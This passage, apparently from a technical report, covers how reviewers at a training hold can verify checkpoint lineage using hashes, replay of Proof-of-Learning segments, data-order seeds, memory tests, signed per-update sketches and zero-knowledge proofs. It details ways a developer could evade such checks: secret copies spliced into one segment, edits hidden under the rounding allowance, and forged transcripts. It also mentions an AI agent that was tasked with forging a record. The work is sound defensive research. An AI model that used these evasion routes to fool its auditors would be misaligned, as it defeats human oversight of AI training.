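Comparing hashes checks the stored numbers. The reviewer can also check how the models behave by giving the loaded model and the sealed copy the same secret prompts and comparing their next-token probabilities. This catches faults such as the swapped matrices, and it doesn't depend on the hashing program reporting correct hashes.

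Two identical models can give slightly different probabilities. To account for this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly. They averaged the log probabilities for the first output token in each set of answers and measured the gap between the two averages. To judge whether the gap was larger than chance would produce, they randomly reassigned the answers between the two sets many times and recalculated the gap each time.

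They tried this on 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using ten answers from each side of the comparison. On average, an altered version scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The test could detect a single fine-tuning step on a single conversation. Adapters were much harder to detect because, in the model they measured, one step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

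A difference in outputs doesn't show what caused it. Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which could have come from new weights, new software or new chips. When they had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. A reviewer at a hold can demand an explanation, and can remove most of the ambiguity by running both models on the same type of chip with the same software.

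Matching outputs are weaker evidence than matching hashes. A developer might alter a model to behave differently only after a rare phrase that the reviewer is unlikely to try. Outputs also do not reveal the optimizer state, the data or the settings. The developer could even route the prompts to an approved copy elsewhere, unless the inspectors control the cluster's connections during the test.

### Differences with an innocent explanation

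Some honest restarts will fail at least one check. Developers will resist the checks if reviewers treat every mismatch as cheating. But if reviewers accept mismatches without scrutiny, a developer who swaps the model can pass off the resulting mismatch as innocent.

| Difference | What the checks show | How the reviewer can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| State split over a different number of chips | File hashes change | Hash the weights by name and position |
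| New number format | Every piece of the weights differs | Rerun the declared conversion on the approved file |
| Damaged drive | A few pieces differ | Restore those pieces from the sealed copy and hash again |
| New learning rate or data mix | Weights match, but settings or data don't | Compare the old and new versions and approve or reject the change |

Checkpoints are routinely split in new ways. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) reports 1,870 cases in six months on one company's platform when pre-training resumed, 13,080 when work moved between stages of training, and 19,844 for evaluations. A reviewer who relied on plain file hashes would therefore get frequent false alarms.

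A declared conversion is easy to test because rounding follows fixed rules. The developer hands over the conversion program, the jointly controlled machine runs it on the approved file, and the output should match the loaded weights bit for bit. Converting from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers loses nothing, so converting back should also return the original exactly. The reviewer has to read the program first because it could contain instructions that alter the model. Rerunning the program would also repeat any honest mistake in it, such as swapping rows and columns, and the hashes would still match. The reviewer should therefore also compare the model's loss on a secret text before and after conversion.

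Some methods of saving checkpoints deliberately allow a restarted run to differ slightly from the original. *LayerCheck* (Sun and Huang, 2026) saves space by storing only some of the model's layers each time, so a restart combines layers from different steps. In the paper's tests, the loss after a restart stayed within 0.54% of the loss in an uninterrupted run. A hold agreement should require a complete save at the final step, which rules this method out for the approved checkpoint.

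A developer could also have an honest reason to load a different checkpoint. As *SCOUT* (2026) notes, a checksum can confirm that the stored bytes are the ones the software captured, but not that the chips calculated them correctly. If engineers discover during the hold that a faulty chip corrupted the weights before the save, they will want to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The reviewer can check that checkpoint against the commitments filed during the run, but it is not the model the evaluators tested, so it needs its own approval, perhaps after a shorter evaluation.

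A new learning rate or data mix doesn't change the tested weights, but it does change what the model learns next. The agreement could list which changes need only a declaration, such as a modest cut in the learning rate, and which need consent, such as adding a large set of virology papers.

If the checkpoints don't match, the run should stay stopped until the developer has explained why. Each day of waiting would cost about $0.9 to 1.8 million on the reference cluster, so both sides have a reason to settle quickly. The pattern of differing pieces in the Merkle tree can help identify the cause. Extra training changes at least some weights in nearly every piece, whereas a failing drive usually damages a few. But a deliberate edit can also affect only a few pieces, so the reviewer shouldn't accept "drive failure" as the explanation without restoring the damaged pieces. If the two sides can't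 agree, the developer can load the sealed copy and restart without settling the dispute about the other file.

### When the record is incomplete

If the developer has lost the salts, or nobody recorded the order in which the engineers hashed the weights, the reviewer can still compare the loaded weights directly with a sealed copy, without statistics. If there is no sealed copy, the best substitute is the token probabilities recorded during the evaluation, because they come from the approved model itself. If those are missing too, the reviewer may have only an earlier checkpoint or the training data, and has to ask whether the loaded model comes from the declared run at all.

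*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began from separate random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units that a programmer could reorder, together with their connections, without changing any output. The random starting weights determine the order of the units, and further training mostly preserves it. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent.

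Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share Llama 7B's architecture. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data with different random starts and data orders, then ran four versions of the test at four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

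Reordering the units after training defeats the basic test. A more robust version matches the units by their activity on sample text. It still identified a related model after researchers retrained any one of the model's 32 main processing blocks from scratch, but its error rate has only been estimated from experiments, not proved. *Training Leaves Traces* reports a similar comparison that perfectly separated descendants from independent models on two small benchmarks, even after weight changes that left the outputs the same.

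*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the training data instead. Models remember text seen later in training slightly better than text seen earlier, so the probabilities that a model assigns to its training examples correlate weakly with the order in which it saw them. The test measures this correlation using the recorded order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would show a correlation only by chance, so the researchers can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly.

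Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six. The test needed about 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. The results also suggested that the Pythia model labelled as trained on data without duplicates had been trained on the full data, which would fit the identical weights described above. The reviewer doesn't need a copy of the approved weights for this test, but does need the training text in the order it was used. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to share all of it could disclose a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

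Neither test can distinguish the approved checkpoint from a copy with a little more training. Zhu and colleagues correctly classed one model as related after it had trained on 750 billion further tokens, about three days of the reference run. Kuditipudi and colleagues still detected the original data order in a model that had trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens. This persistence helps in tracing stolen models but not in checking a restart. In principle, a copy's extra training would leave its own trace of data order, but the reviewer would need the secret text to find it.

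A newer method tries to tell which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, add a third model from the same family as a witness. Seen from a parent, the changes that lead to two of its children usually point in unrelated directions. Seen from one child, the paths to the parent and to the other child overlap, because both lead back through the parent. The method was right in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models. According to their analysis, it picks the right parent when

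ρ < λ / 2

where ρ measures how closely the changes in the child and the witness align (from −1 to 1), and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. If a copy's secret training changed it by only a hundredth as much as the witness had changed, ρ would have to be below 0.005. The method is thus weakest for slight extra training, and Li and colleagues didn't validate it against deliberate tampering.

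### How long a passed check lasts

If all the checks pass and the inspectors controlled the cluster's connections, the reviewer has good evidence that the chips held the evaluated weights and the recorded optimizer state, data position and settings just before the first update. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the weights, could give similar evidence without a jointly controlled machine.

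The restarted run stops matching the approved checkpoint exactly after the first update. The inspectors can control which files the cluster loads, but only until the next interruption, and the reference run was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average.

The reviewer can extend that control by requiring the software to log a hash of every checkpoint it saves or loads. Each loaded checkpoint's hash should match that of a checkpoint saved earlier in the same run. The log would be small even with several restarts a day. It would expose a swapped file if the logging program records hashes correctly, but matching hashes can't show what data or code the cluster used between saves.

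## Replaying parts of the run to confirm where later weights came from

A day after a correct restart, the reference cluster has run about 14,400 more training steps. By then the inspectors may have left, and the next hold point may be weeks away. The checkpoint log wouldn't reveal a model swapped in the chips' memory between two saves, because the next checkpoint would contain the new model and its hash would be logged as usual. A copy trained on hidden chips during the pause could enter the declared run this way.

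To rule this out, the reviewer needs evidence about the training steps between the approved checkpoint and the next hold. Repeating all of them would take as much computing as the run itself. With much less computing, the reviewer can pick a few recorded pieces after the developer has filed the record, replay them, and compare the results with the record.

### The training transcript and Proof-of-Learning

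Replay depends on a training transcript, which lists the saved checkpoints in order, along with the data and settings that led from each one to the next. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for making and checking such transcripts. The method was meant to help an owner prove that it trained a model someone else claims, and to help a company check work it had handed to computers it didn't trust.

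During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. For every step, it also logs which pieces of data it used, a hash of those pieces, and settings such as the learning rate. If the data are secret, the developer can file only the hashes and reveal the data later, for the pieces the reviewer asks about. The check then has four steps:

1. The reviewer checks where the starting weights came from. They should be random numbers from the declared distribution, or have a transcript of their own.
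2. The reviewer measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch (one full pass through the data), the reviewer picks the segments with the largest movements.
4. The reviewer loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, reruns the logged steps, and accepts the segment if the result lies within a small distance, δ, of the recorded checkpoint.

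Jia and colleagues choose the largest weight changes to replay because normal training changes the weights a little at a time. A forger who wants to reach a particular model with little computation usually has to make a large change somewhere.

The first of these steps is easier at a hold point than in general. A run that starts from earlier weights needs proof of where those weights came from, which Jia and colleagues call a chain of trust. Here the chain can begin at the approved checkpoint, because the reviewer already has a commitment to it. The transcript in *Proof-of-Learning* stores only weights, so the developer of a language model would also have to save the optimizer state.

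The rule allows a distance δ because a rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Jia and colleagues measured this error on two image classifiers trained on 50,000 small images for 78,000 steps. They compared it with the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. For the smaller classifier, replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Replaying the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave about 95%, so the replayed model was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Replay therefore works only on short segments. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, or every 390 steps, kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models.

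### False transcripts and the defences against them

From 2022 on, other papers showed how to produce false transcripts that passed these checks. Jia and other members of the original team co-wrote one of them. The forgeries exploited choices the scheme left to the developer, including the starting weights and the content and order of the training data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes the allowance for hardware error as another weakness.

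Baker and colleagues say a transcript should be both faithful, meaning that rerunning the declared work gives the declared results, and unique, meaning that nobody could have produced it without doing the work. Replay tests only faithfulness. To make the transcript unique, the agreement has to restrict what the developer may do, and each restriction removes some of the freedom that forgers used.

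One option is to limit the computing available for forgery, by accounting for all the developer's chip time. Another is to require that a replay also reproduce values that network taps recorded during the run. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the structure of the training code, since code that loads finished weights from a data file would replay perfectly. Honest training code has the form

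W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

where W_i stands for the weights before step i, g_i is the gradient that the model's error on batch i produces, and u is the optimizer's rule for turning gradients into an update. The reviewer could require u to be short, for example under 10,000 characters of code, which leaves no room for hidden weights.

It is unclear which set of restrictions would be enough. Baker and colleagues call the approach heuristic and expect that someone may find new attacks, though any new attack would have to get past many restrictions at once.

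### Fixing the order of the data in advance

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the best-known defences in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They define a Proof-of-Training-Data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a reviewer of which data produced a given set of weights. Shavit's proposal for chips that log their own memory needed such a procedure but did not supply one. *Proof-of-Learning* guards against forgers who want to use less computing than the original training took. Choi and colleagues also want to stop forgers who will use more, which better describes a state hiding a training run.

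Their first defence takes the data order out of the developer's hands. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes, adds a random number and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand)

Here d_1 to d_a are the data items and s_rand is a 32-bit random number that the developer picks. A public program uses the seed s to generate the starting weights, the data order, and a set of held-out test items. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different seed and order. A forger therefore can't craft data to push the model in a chosen direction at a chosen moment, because the forger doesn't know the order until all the data are final.

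At a hold point, the reviewer could instead supply the random number that sets the data order, and do so only when the run restarts. This would prevent a form of cheating that replay alone can't detect. During the pause, the developer could secretly continue the declared run on hidden chips, with exactly the recorded data, order and settings. After the restart, it could file those results bit by bit as if the declared cluster had just produced them. Every segment would replay correctly, because only the date of the computation was false. If the data order depends on a number that didn't exist during the pause, nobody could have trained in that order before the restart. Baker and colleagues describe the general idea of making results depend on a value from the reviewer to prove that they came later. The new order would replace the one recorded at the stop, so the agreement has to allow for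 this change.

The defence doesn't suit developers who arrange their data in a deliberate sequence, for instance from easy to hard. If the developer adds data during the run, as Meta did with the reference run, Choi and colleagues suggest calculating a new seed for each addition. This works as long as each addition is large enough that nobody can try all its possible orders.

### Testing what the model has just read

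A seed only helps if the reviewer can tell whether the developer really used the order it produced. Replay can show this for a few segments, but it costs too much to run on all of them. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test, based on their observation that a language model briefly overfits to recent text, meaning that it predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this for a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

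M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d)

where the loss is the model's prediction error. If the developer trained on a text during a given segment, M should rise sharply between the checkpoint before the segment and the one after it. It then fades slowly as the model trains on other text. The reviewer can take a small sample of the declared text for each segment, calculate M at several checkpoints, and see whether the peak comes where the transcript puts it.

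One experiment trained GPT-2, an older model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. On average, M for each segment was highest at the checkpoint right after it. This pattern disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a random data order that the run had not used. The Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights showed the same effect, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Sampling 1% of the text was enough, and the new tests together used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

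The same measurement gives an estimate of how much declared text the developer skipped. The reviewer calculates how much M rose during the segment for the declared texts and for unseen ones, then finds the level that only 10% of the unseen texts fall below. Suppose that in an honest segment just 1% of the declared texts fall below it. If the developer skipped half the declared texts, about 5.5% would. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an estimate of 55%, slightly more than the true half. The estimate is an upper bound (even the honest segment would give 10%), so the reviewer should use it to choose segments for replay and not as proof of cheating. In the GPT-2 experiments, it separated honest segments from ones with as little as 5% of the text missing.

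Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of forgery and recorded which checks caught them:

| What the developer does | Size of the change in the weights | Memory test | Replay of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs into one transcript | Large jump at the join | Memory of earlier text breaks off | Fails |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth the jump | Looks normal | Expected peak missing | Fails |
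| Skips some declared text | Little sign of it | Estimates the share skipped | Fails |
| Adds undeclared text | Jump, if the text is concentrated in few segments | No sign | Fails |
| Makes a very small edit to the weights | No sign | No sign | Can pass within the allowed distance |

The fourth row matters most at a hold point. In the experiments, adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% computer code, to a single segment did not change the memory test's result. The weights did move noticeably further than usual in that segment, and a replay confirmed the difference. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the memory test. Such tests detect added data poorly because a model can remember every declared text as expected even if it also trained on undeclared text.

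Secretly training a copy during the hold is a case of added data. The copy shares the declared run's whole history up to the hold, so its memory of earlier text won't break off as it did when Choi and colleagues joined two separate runs. If the developer also trains the copy on the declared text just before inserting it, the copy will probably pass the memory test. The remaining evidence would be the jump in the weights and a replay.

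The experiments were also limited to models of at most 1 billion weights, 1/405 as many as in the reference run, and the effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The reviewer needs access to the data, weights and code, which in practice means working in a data centre that both sides trust.

RL is the largest gap. Choi and colleagues exclude it because the seed has to come from data that exist before training, and RL generates data during training. Baker and colleagues think the reviewer might instead check that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that helps a forger. A reviewer could also replay an RL segment if the developer logged the tasks, attempts, scores and random seeds. The replay would have to cover the attempts and grading as well as the weight updates. A random number from the reviewer could still fix the order of the tasks, but not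 what the model writes.

### Why an honest rerun gives slightly different numbers

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the 16-bit format FP16, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which can't be stored in FP16 and is rounded to −65,504, so the final sum is 0.

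Different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) ran the same short calculation on two Nvidia chips. The correct answer is 0.002, but an A100 gave 0.0020 and an L40S gave 0. Even on one kind of chip, thousands of small tasks run at once and finish in varying order because memory access times vary. Srivastava and colleagues found that three types of chip still produced different models with the same software version, the same random seed and all the settings for repeatable results switched on.

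Each difference is tiny, but the differences grow because every training step builds on the one before. The reviewer has to allow for them, and a dishonest developer can hide deliberate changes within that allowance. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the allowance, δ, at about the average size of a few training updates. A developer could then move the weights by slightly less than δ in each segment, always in the same direction. Every replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, so no single replay would show anything wrong, but the total change could become large over thousands of segments. Training would counteract some of this, and nobody has shown how far a developer could get in a large language model. Badash and colleagues warn that small errors that are safe to ignore in ordinary use may not be safe when someone exploits them.

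### What exact repeatability costs

If the developer makes every operation repeatable, the reviewer doesn't need to allow for numerical differences. Replaying an honestly reported segment gives exactly the same bits, so the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. Even a tiny edit then causes a mismatch, provided the reviewer replays the segment that contains it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2% of training time, based on a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Most of it comes from the backward pass through the model's attention layers, and newer software may reduce it. If the reference run were held at its midpoint, the overhead would add between half a day and just under three days to the second half.

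The estimate doesn't cover every way of dividing a model among chips. Large models often split individual matrices across the chips in a server, which must then add up their partial results at every layer. The repeatable settings for that exchange cut its speed by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose special software to avoid the loss, but until it exists, a developer with such a setup would face an overhead much higher than 8.2%. In the older experiments by Jia and colleagues, repeatable settings lowered the smaller image classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point, and the distance between the replayed model and the original was still more than half that between an unrelated model and the original. The settings didn't help with the larger classifier.

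Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to get matching results on different chips. Srivastava and colleagues calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences because they are in the last digits. But when a result falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round up and the other down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in the close cases, and the reviewer's chip rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

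The developer has to store the rounding choices and calculate in higher precision than the model needs, which is a heavy burden at the scale of the reference run. Badash and colleagues, who include Srivastava and Boneh, mention the storage required as a drawback. Their system, Hawkeye, doesn't change the training. They worked out how Nvidia's chips add numbers by feeding them groups of large values that cancel out and seeing which small values remained in the sum. They then wrote a program that imitates the chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices bit for bit on three generations of chip, including the one the H100 belongs to.

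Hawkeye is better suited to checking single matrix multiplications than whole steps. The largest step of the reference run takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. At a trillion operations per second, which is probably generous, a processor would need more than a year to imitate that step. The program also covers only matrix multiplication, so the two sides would still have to fix the order of software-controlled work, such as adding up results from different chips.

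For most replays, the simplest solution is to use the same type of chip as the original run, but Choi and colleagues point out that the reviewer may not be able to get enough of them. They suggest asking the developer to rerun a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. The reviewer then picks a shorter segment of that rerun, and the two sides repeat this until the segment is small enough for the reviewer's own machines.

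Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search to settle disputes. If a replay doesn't match, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the disputed segment, then halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. Six comparisons are enough to find the first step that differs in a 48-step segment. A third party can then rerun just that step. A developer that doesn't supply a hash in time fails the check.

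### Replaying 300 segments out of 10,000

Suppose the reference run restarts after a hold at its midpoint, and the next hold comes at the end of pre-training, about 34 days of computing later. The developer divides this period into 10,000 segments, each about 48 steps or five minutes long, and files a hash of the training state at the end of each. If the developer has altered 1% of the segments, 300 random replays have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered segment (1 − 0.99^300, from the sampling formula given earlier).

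The 300 replays repeat 3% of the original computation, which would take about one day on the full cluster and cost roughly $0.9 to 1.8 million. The reviewer could also spread the work over the 34 days on 512 H100s, which would be just enough to keep up.

Storage is a bigger problem than the replays. To replay any segment, the reviewer needs the complete 4.05 TB training state from its start. The cluster would have to write about 14 GB per second continuously, and 10,000 saved states would fill about 40,000 TB, which would cost about $1.8 million at the 2024 drive price given earlier. *Training Witnesses* criticises methods of this kind because saving and replaying checkpoints is expensive for both the developer and the reviewer.

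The reviewer can reduce the storage needed by choosing segments every day instead of at the end. At the end of each day, the developer files the hashes of about 300 segments, and the reviewer waits until they are filed before drawing nine segments at random. Once those nine have been copied, the developer can delete the rest, so it never has to store more than about 1,200 TB. Deleting them also leaves fewer old checkpoints that someone could use to start a hidden run.

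Saving less often also reduces storage, but the replays then require more computation. If the developer saved the state every 48 minutes, there would be only 1,000 segments. The reviewer would still need about 300 replays to catch a developer who had altered 1% of the segments, and those replays would repeat 30% of the run's computation.

### How one altered segment escapes

A developer that wants to insert a different model needs to alter only one segment, not 1% of them. Suppose segment 5,000 of 10,000 starts with the declared model and ends with the secret copy. If the developer trains the copy honestly from segment 5,001 onward, the reviewer can replay any of the other 9,999 segments and find nothing wrong. A reviewer who replays 300 segments has a 3% chance of picking the altered one, and would have to replay 9,500 for a 95% chance.

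Baker and colleagues conclude that random replay is unlikely to find such joins and that the reviewer needs tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment. The most useful test here measures how much the weights changed. If the hidden cluster was as large as the declared one, two weeks of secret training equal about 4,200 segments, so inserting the copy in a single segment should cause an obvious jump. The reviewer can replay every segment with an unusually large change, as *Proof-of-Learning* recommends, and choose the other segments to replay at random.

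A smaller insertion is harder to find. Fine-tuning on ten billion tokens takes as much computing as 13 segments, and the jump it causes might look like normal variation. The developer could also spread the extra training out to make it less visible, but each segment it touches gives the random replays another chance:

| Segments that share the extra training | Extra training in each | Chance that 300 random replays include one |
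|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times the declared amount | 3% |
| 13 | The same as the declared amount | 33% |
| 130 | A tenth of the declared amount | 98% |

The last row applies only if a replay would reveal training that exceeded the declared amount by a tenth. It will if the run is exactly repeatable. If the reviewer has to allow for hardware differences, the replay might miss the extra training, depending on how large the allowance is.

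The developer could also try to make a concentrated insertion look smaller by secretly training for a while at a lower learning rate than declared, which shrinks the change in the weights. Choi and colleagues mention this method but leave open whether a developer could use it without making the model worse.

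## Step-by-step fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replaying 300 of 10,000 segments leaves the other 9,700 to weaker tests that take less compute. A developer could instead keep a signed record with an entry for every training update, containing short fingerprints of the training state before and after that update. Each update starts from the state where the previous one ended, so the "after" fingerprint in one entry must match the "before" fingerprint in the next. The same rule applies to the entries on either side of a hold.

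Two designs from 2026 would produce a record of this kind. *Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, describes a working prototype in which a program on the developer's machines signs each entry and replays 1% of the updates at once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design, not yet built, in which the developer proves sampled steps cryptographically without showing the reviewer the model.

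### A signed entry for every update

Liu and Sharma want readers of a scientific paper to be able to trust a training run without repeating it. They assume a dishonest trainer who controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage. A separate program runs beside the training job and handles each update as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the update.
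2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state after the update.
3. It calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the record so far. If the number is below 0.01, it replays the update.
4. In a replay, it restores the old state, reruns the declared update, and compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. If the developer saves a checkpoint at this point, it adds a full hash of the weights and a few sampled values.

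The developer can't tell whether an update will be replayed until the result is recorded. The number in step 3 also depends on a secret key inside the program, so the developer can't try many versions of a forged update until one avoids a replay. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature from a key that the program uses only once, so editing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain.

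The declared update is fixed in advance. Modern training software can export one training step as a self-contained program whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the data. Liu and Sharma record a hash of that program. They also measure its size, because a large program could hide a finished model or undeclared training text.

Replaying steps immediately avoids having to store thousands of complete training states. The system copies only the latest optimizer state to the server's main memory, and recovers the old weights by subtracting the last change from the new weights. On the reference cluster, each server would copy about 200 GB every six seconds, or about 4 GB per second for each chip. An H100's connection to main memory can carry many times that.

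### Why a hidden change must be large or show in the sketch

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to calculate, because the program needs one for every update. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix W by a fixed random matrix Q and hash the result:

S = W × Q

If W has *d* columns, Q has *d* rows and *l* columns, where *l* is a small fraction of *d*. The columns of Q are random directions at right angles to each other. The product S, called a sketch, is much smaller than W, and AI chips are built for this kind of multiplication.

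A change to the weights leaves the sketch the same only if the change multiplied by Q is zero. This imposes *l* separate conditions on each altered row of W. Because the directions are random, with probability one no change to *l* or fewer weights in a row can satisfy them all. Many matrices in the reference model have 16,384 columns. If *l* were 1% of that, or 164, a developer would have to alter at least 165 weights in every row it touched, and make their effects on the sketch cancel exactly, to keep the sketch unchanged.

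A replay catches any wrong update that changes the sketch. If the developer has balanced the change so that the sketch stays the same, the replay still compares one weight chosen at random, and a change that touches many weights is more likely to include that one. Liu and Sharma prove that an altered update of this kind escapes with a probability of at most

1 − p × G / N

where p is the share of updates that the program replays, N is the number of weights, and G is the smallest number of weights that the hidden change could touch. With 1% replay and a change spread over every row, G/N in the example is also about 1%, so one such update escapes up to 99.99% of the time. A developer who repeated the trick in 30,000 updates would face about a 95% chance of discovery.

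The formula also shows that the method offers little protection against a single forged update. The sketch ties the end of one update to the start of the next, and a saved checkpoint to the record. It doesn't show that the update in between followed the declared calculation, which only a replay can test. If 1% of updates are replayed, a developer who swapped in a secretly trained copy during one update would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, even without trying to fool the sketch. The chance of catching the cheat would reach 95% only if the forgery extended over about 300 updates.

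The program might close this gap by also recording how far each sketch moved during the update, since random projections roughly preserve the relative sizes of changes. It could then replay every update with an unusual jump, as well as the random 1%. The prototype's record stores only hashes of the sketches, which don't show the size of a change.

### What the tests found, and what they assume

Liu and Sharma tested dense GPT-style models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. At the largest size, on two H100 chips, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more chip memory. If the slowdown were the same on the reference cluster, it would add about six and a half days to the run's 34-day second half and cost roughly $6 to 12 million. The slowdown might be smaller there, because the system does much of its copying while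 the chips wait to exchange results, and large clusters spend more time waiting.

With 1% replay, the system almost always caught a trainer who swapped, added or left out enough text to poison a model, based on the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient. But these attacks were spread evenly over many updates, so the replays had many chances to catch them. The results are only weak evidence of whether the system would catch a swap at a single moment.

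In the most demanding test, an attacker who knew the projection directions optimized a 100-million-weight model against the sketch. The attacker tried to change the model's answers on chosen 64-token sequences while keeping the sketch and the model's answers on training text the same. One version of the attack allowed only changes that would not affect the sketch in exact arithmetic. The system still detected every result that Liu and Sharma plotted, and stronger attacks ruined the model's ordinary predictions. Detection in the restricted version presumably came from rounding errors, so an attacker who controlled the rounding might do better.

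The whole scheme also depends on the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machine and hides its secret keys in deliberately obscured code. The program measures its own code and the training software around it, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. Anyone who extracted the keys could sign a false record of any run. Liu and Sharma tested the software by giving it to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3, with instructions to produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. A state intelligence service could spend months on the same task, with physical access to the machines.

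The formal proofs use a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly in place of the obscured program. This removes the need to trust the developer's machine, but the prototype omits the cryptographic proof for speed.

The record may also reveal more than a developer wants. The program stores a fingerprint for every run of consecutive tokens of a set length, so that a verifier can check whether a given text was in the training data. Liu and Sharma's public website compares these fingerprints with known collections of text. At a hold, a reviewer could use them to look for a banned set of virology papers. A rival with the same record could find out which public sources the developer used, so the reviewer would have to keep the fingerprints private.

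### What a zero-knowledge proof does

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine, but it takes much more computation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reviewer that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the data. The developer first commits to the secret data, then rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. A matrix multiplication becomes many small multiplications and additions, and a function such as an exponential becomes a lookup in a table of correct values. The developer then answers random challenges about the equations. If even one value is false, at least one answer will almost certainly be inconsistent.

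One common technique checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left. In practice, the developer derives the random challenges from a hash of the proof so far, so they can produce the whole proof alone and the reviewer can check it later, usually within seconds.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why producing such a proof takes so long. AI chips are fast at rounded 16-bit arithmetic, while most proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic with far larger numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of adapter training on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total, and the work fits on an 80 GB chip only because the program handles one layer at a time. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two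 to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Proving full training is harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that training runs for a long time, involves randomness, and depends at each step on the state from the previous step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would multiply the compute required by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one six-second step of the reference run would occupy the whole cluster for 35 days, longer than the second half of the run.

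Some researchers have reduced the computation needed by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that proves only the training of an adapter. Each step's proof contains hashes of the state before and after the step, and shows that the data came from a committed set and that the optimizer state changed correctly. The system then folds all the step proofs into one short proof, which would suit a reviewer at a hold. Xia and colleagues list it as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips. The system could cover an adapter that the developer trains with the reviewer's consent during a hold, but not pre-training, which changes every weight.

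A different kind of proof shows that a committed model reaches a stated score on inputs that the auditor picks. The computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of the training run. For a model with 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that the main operations of one such test take 131 seconds. Such a proof wouldn't help trace lineage, because a copy that went on training in secret would probably reach the same score or a better one.

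### A design that proves only samples

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take a third route. Their developer would record hashes throughout the run and afterwards prove only the parts that the reviewer picks at random. The protocol has five stages:

1. **Commitments before training.** The developer publishes one hash that covers the starting weights, the dataset and a private description of a training step. The description sets out the layers, the optimizer, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seeds.
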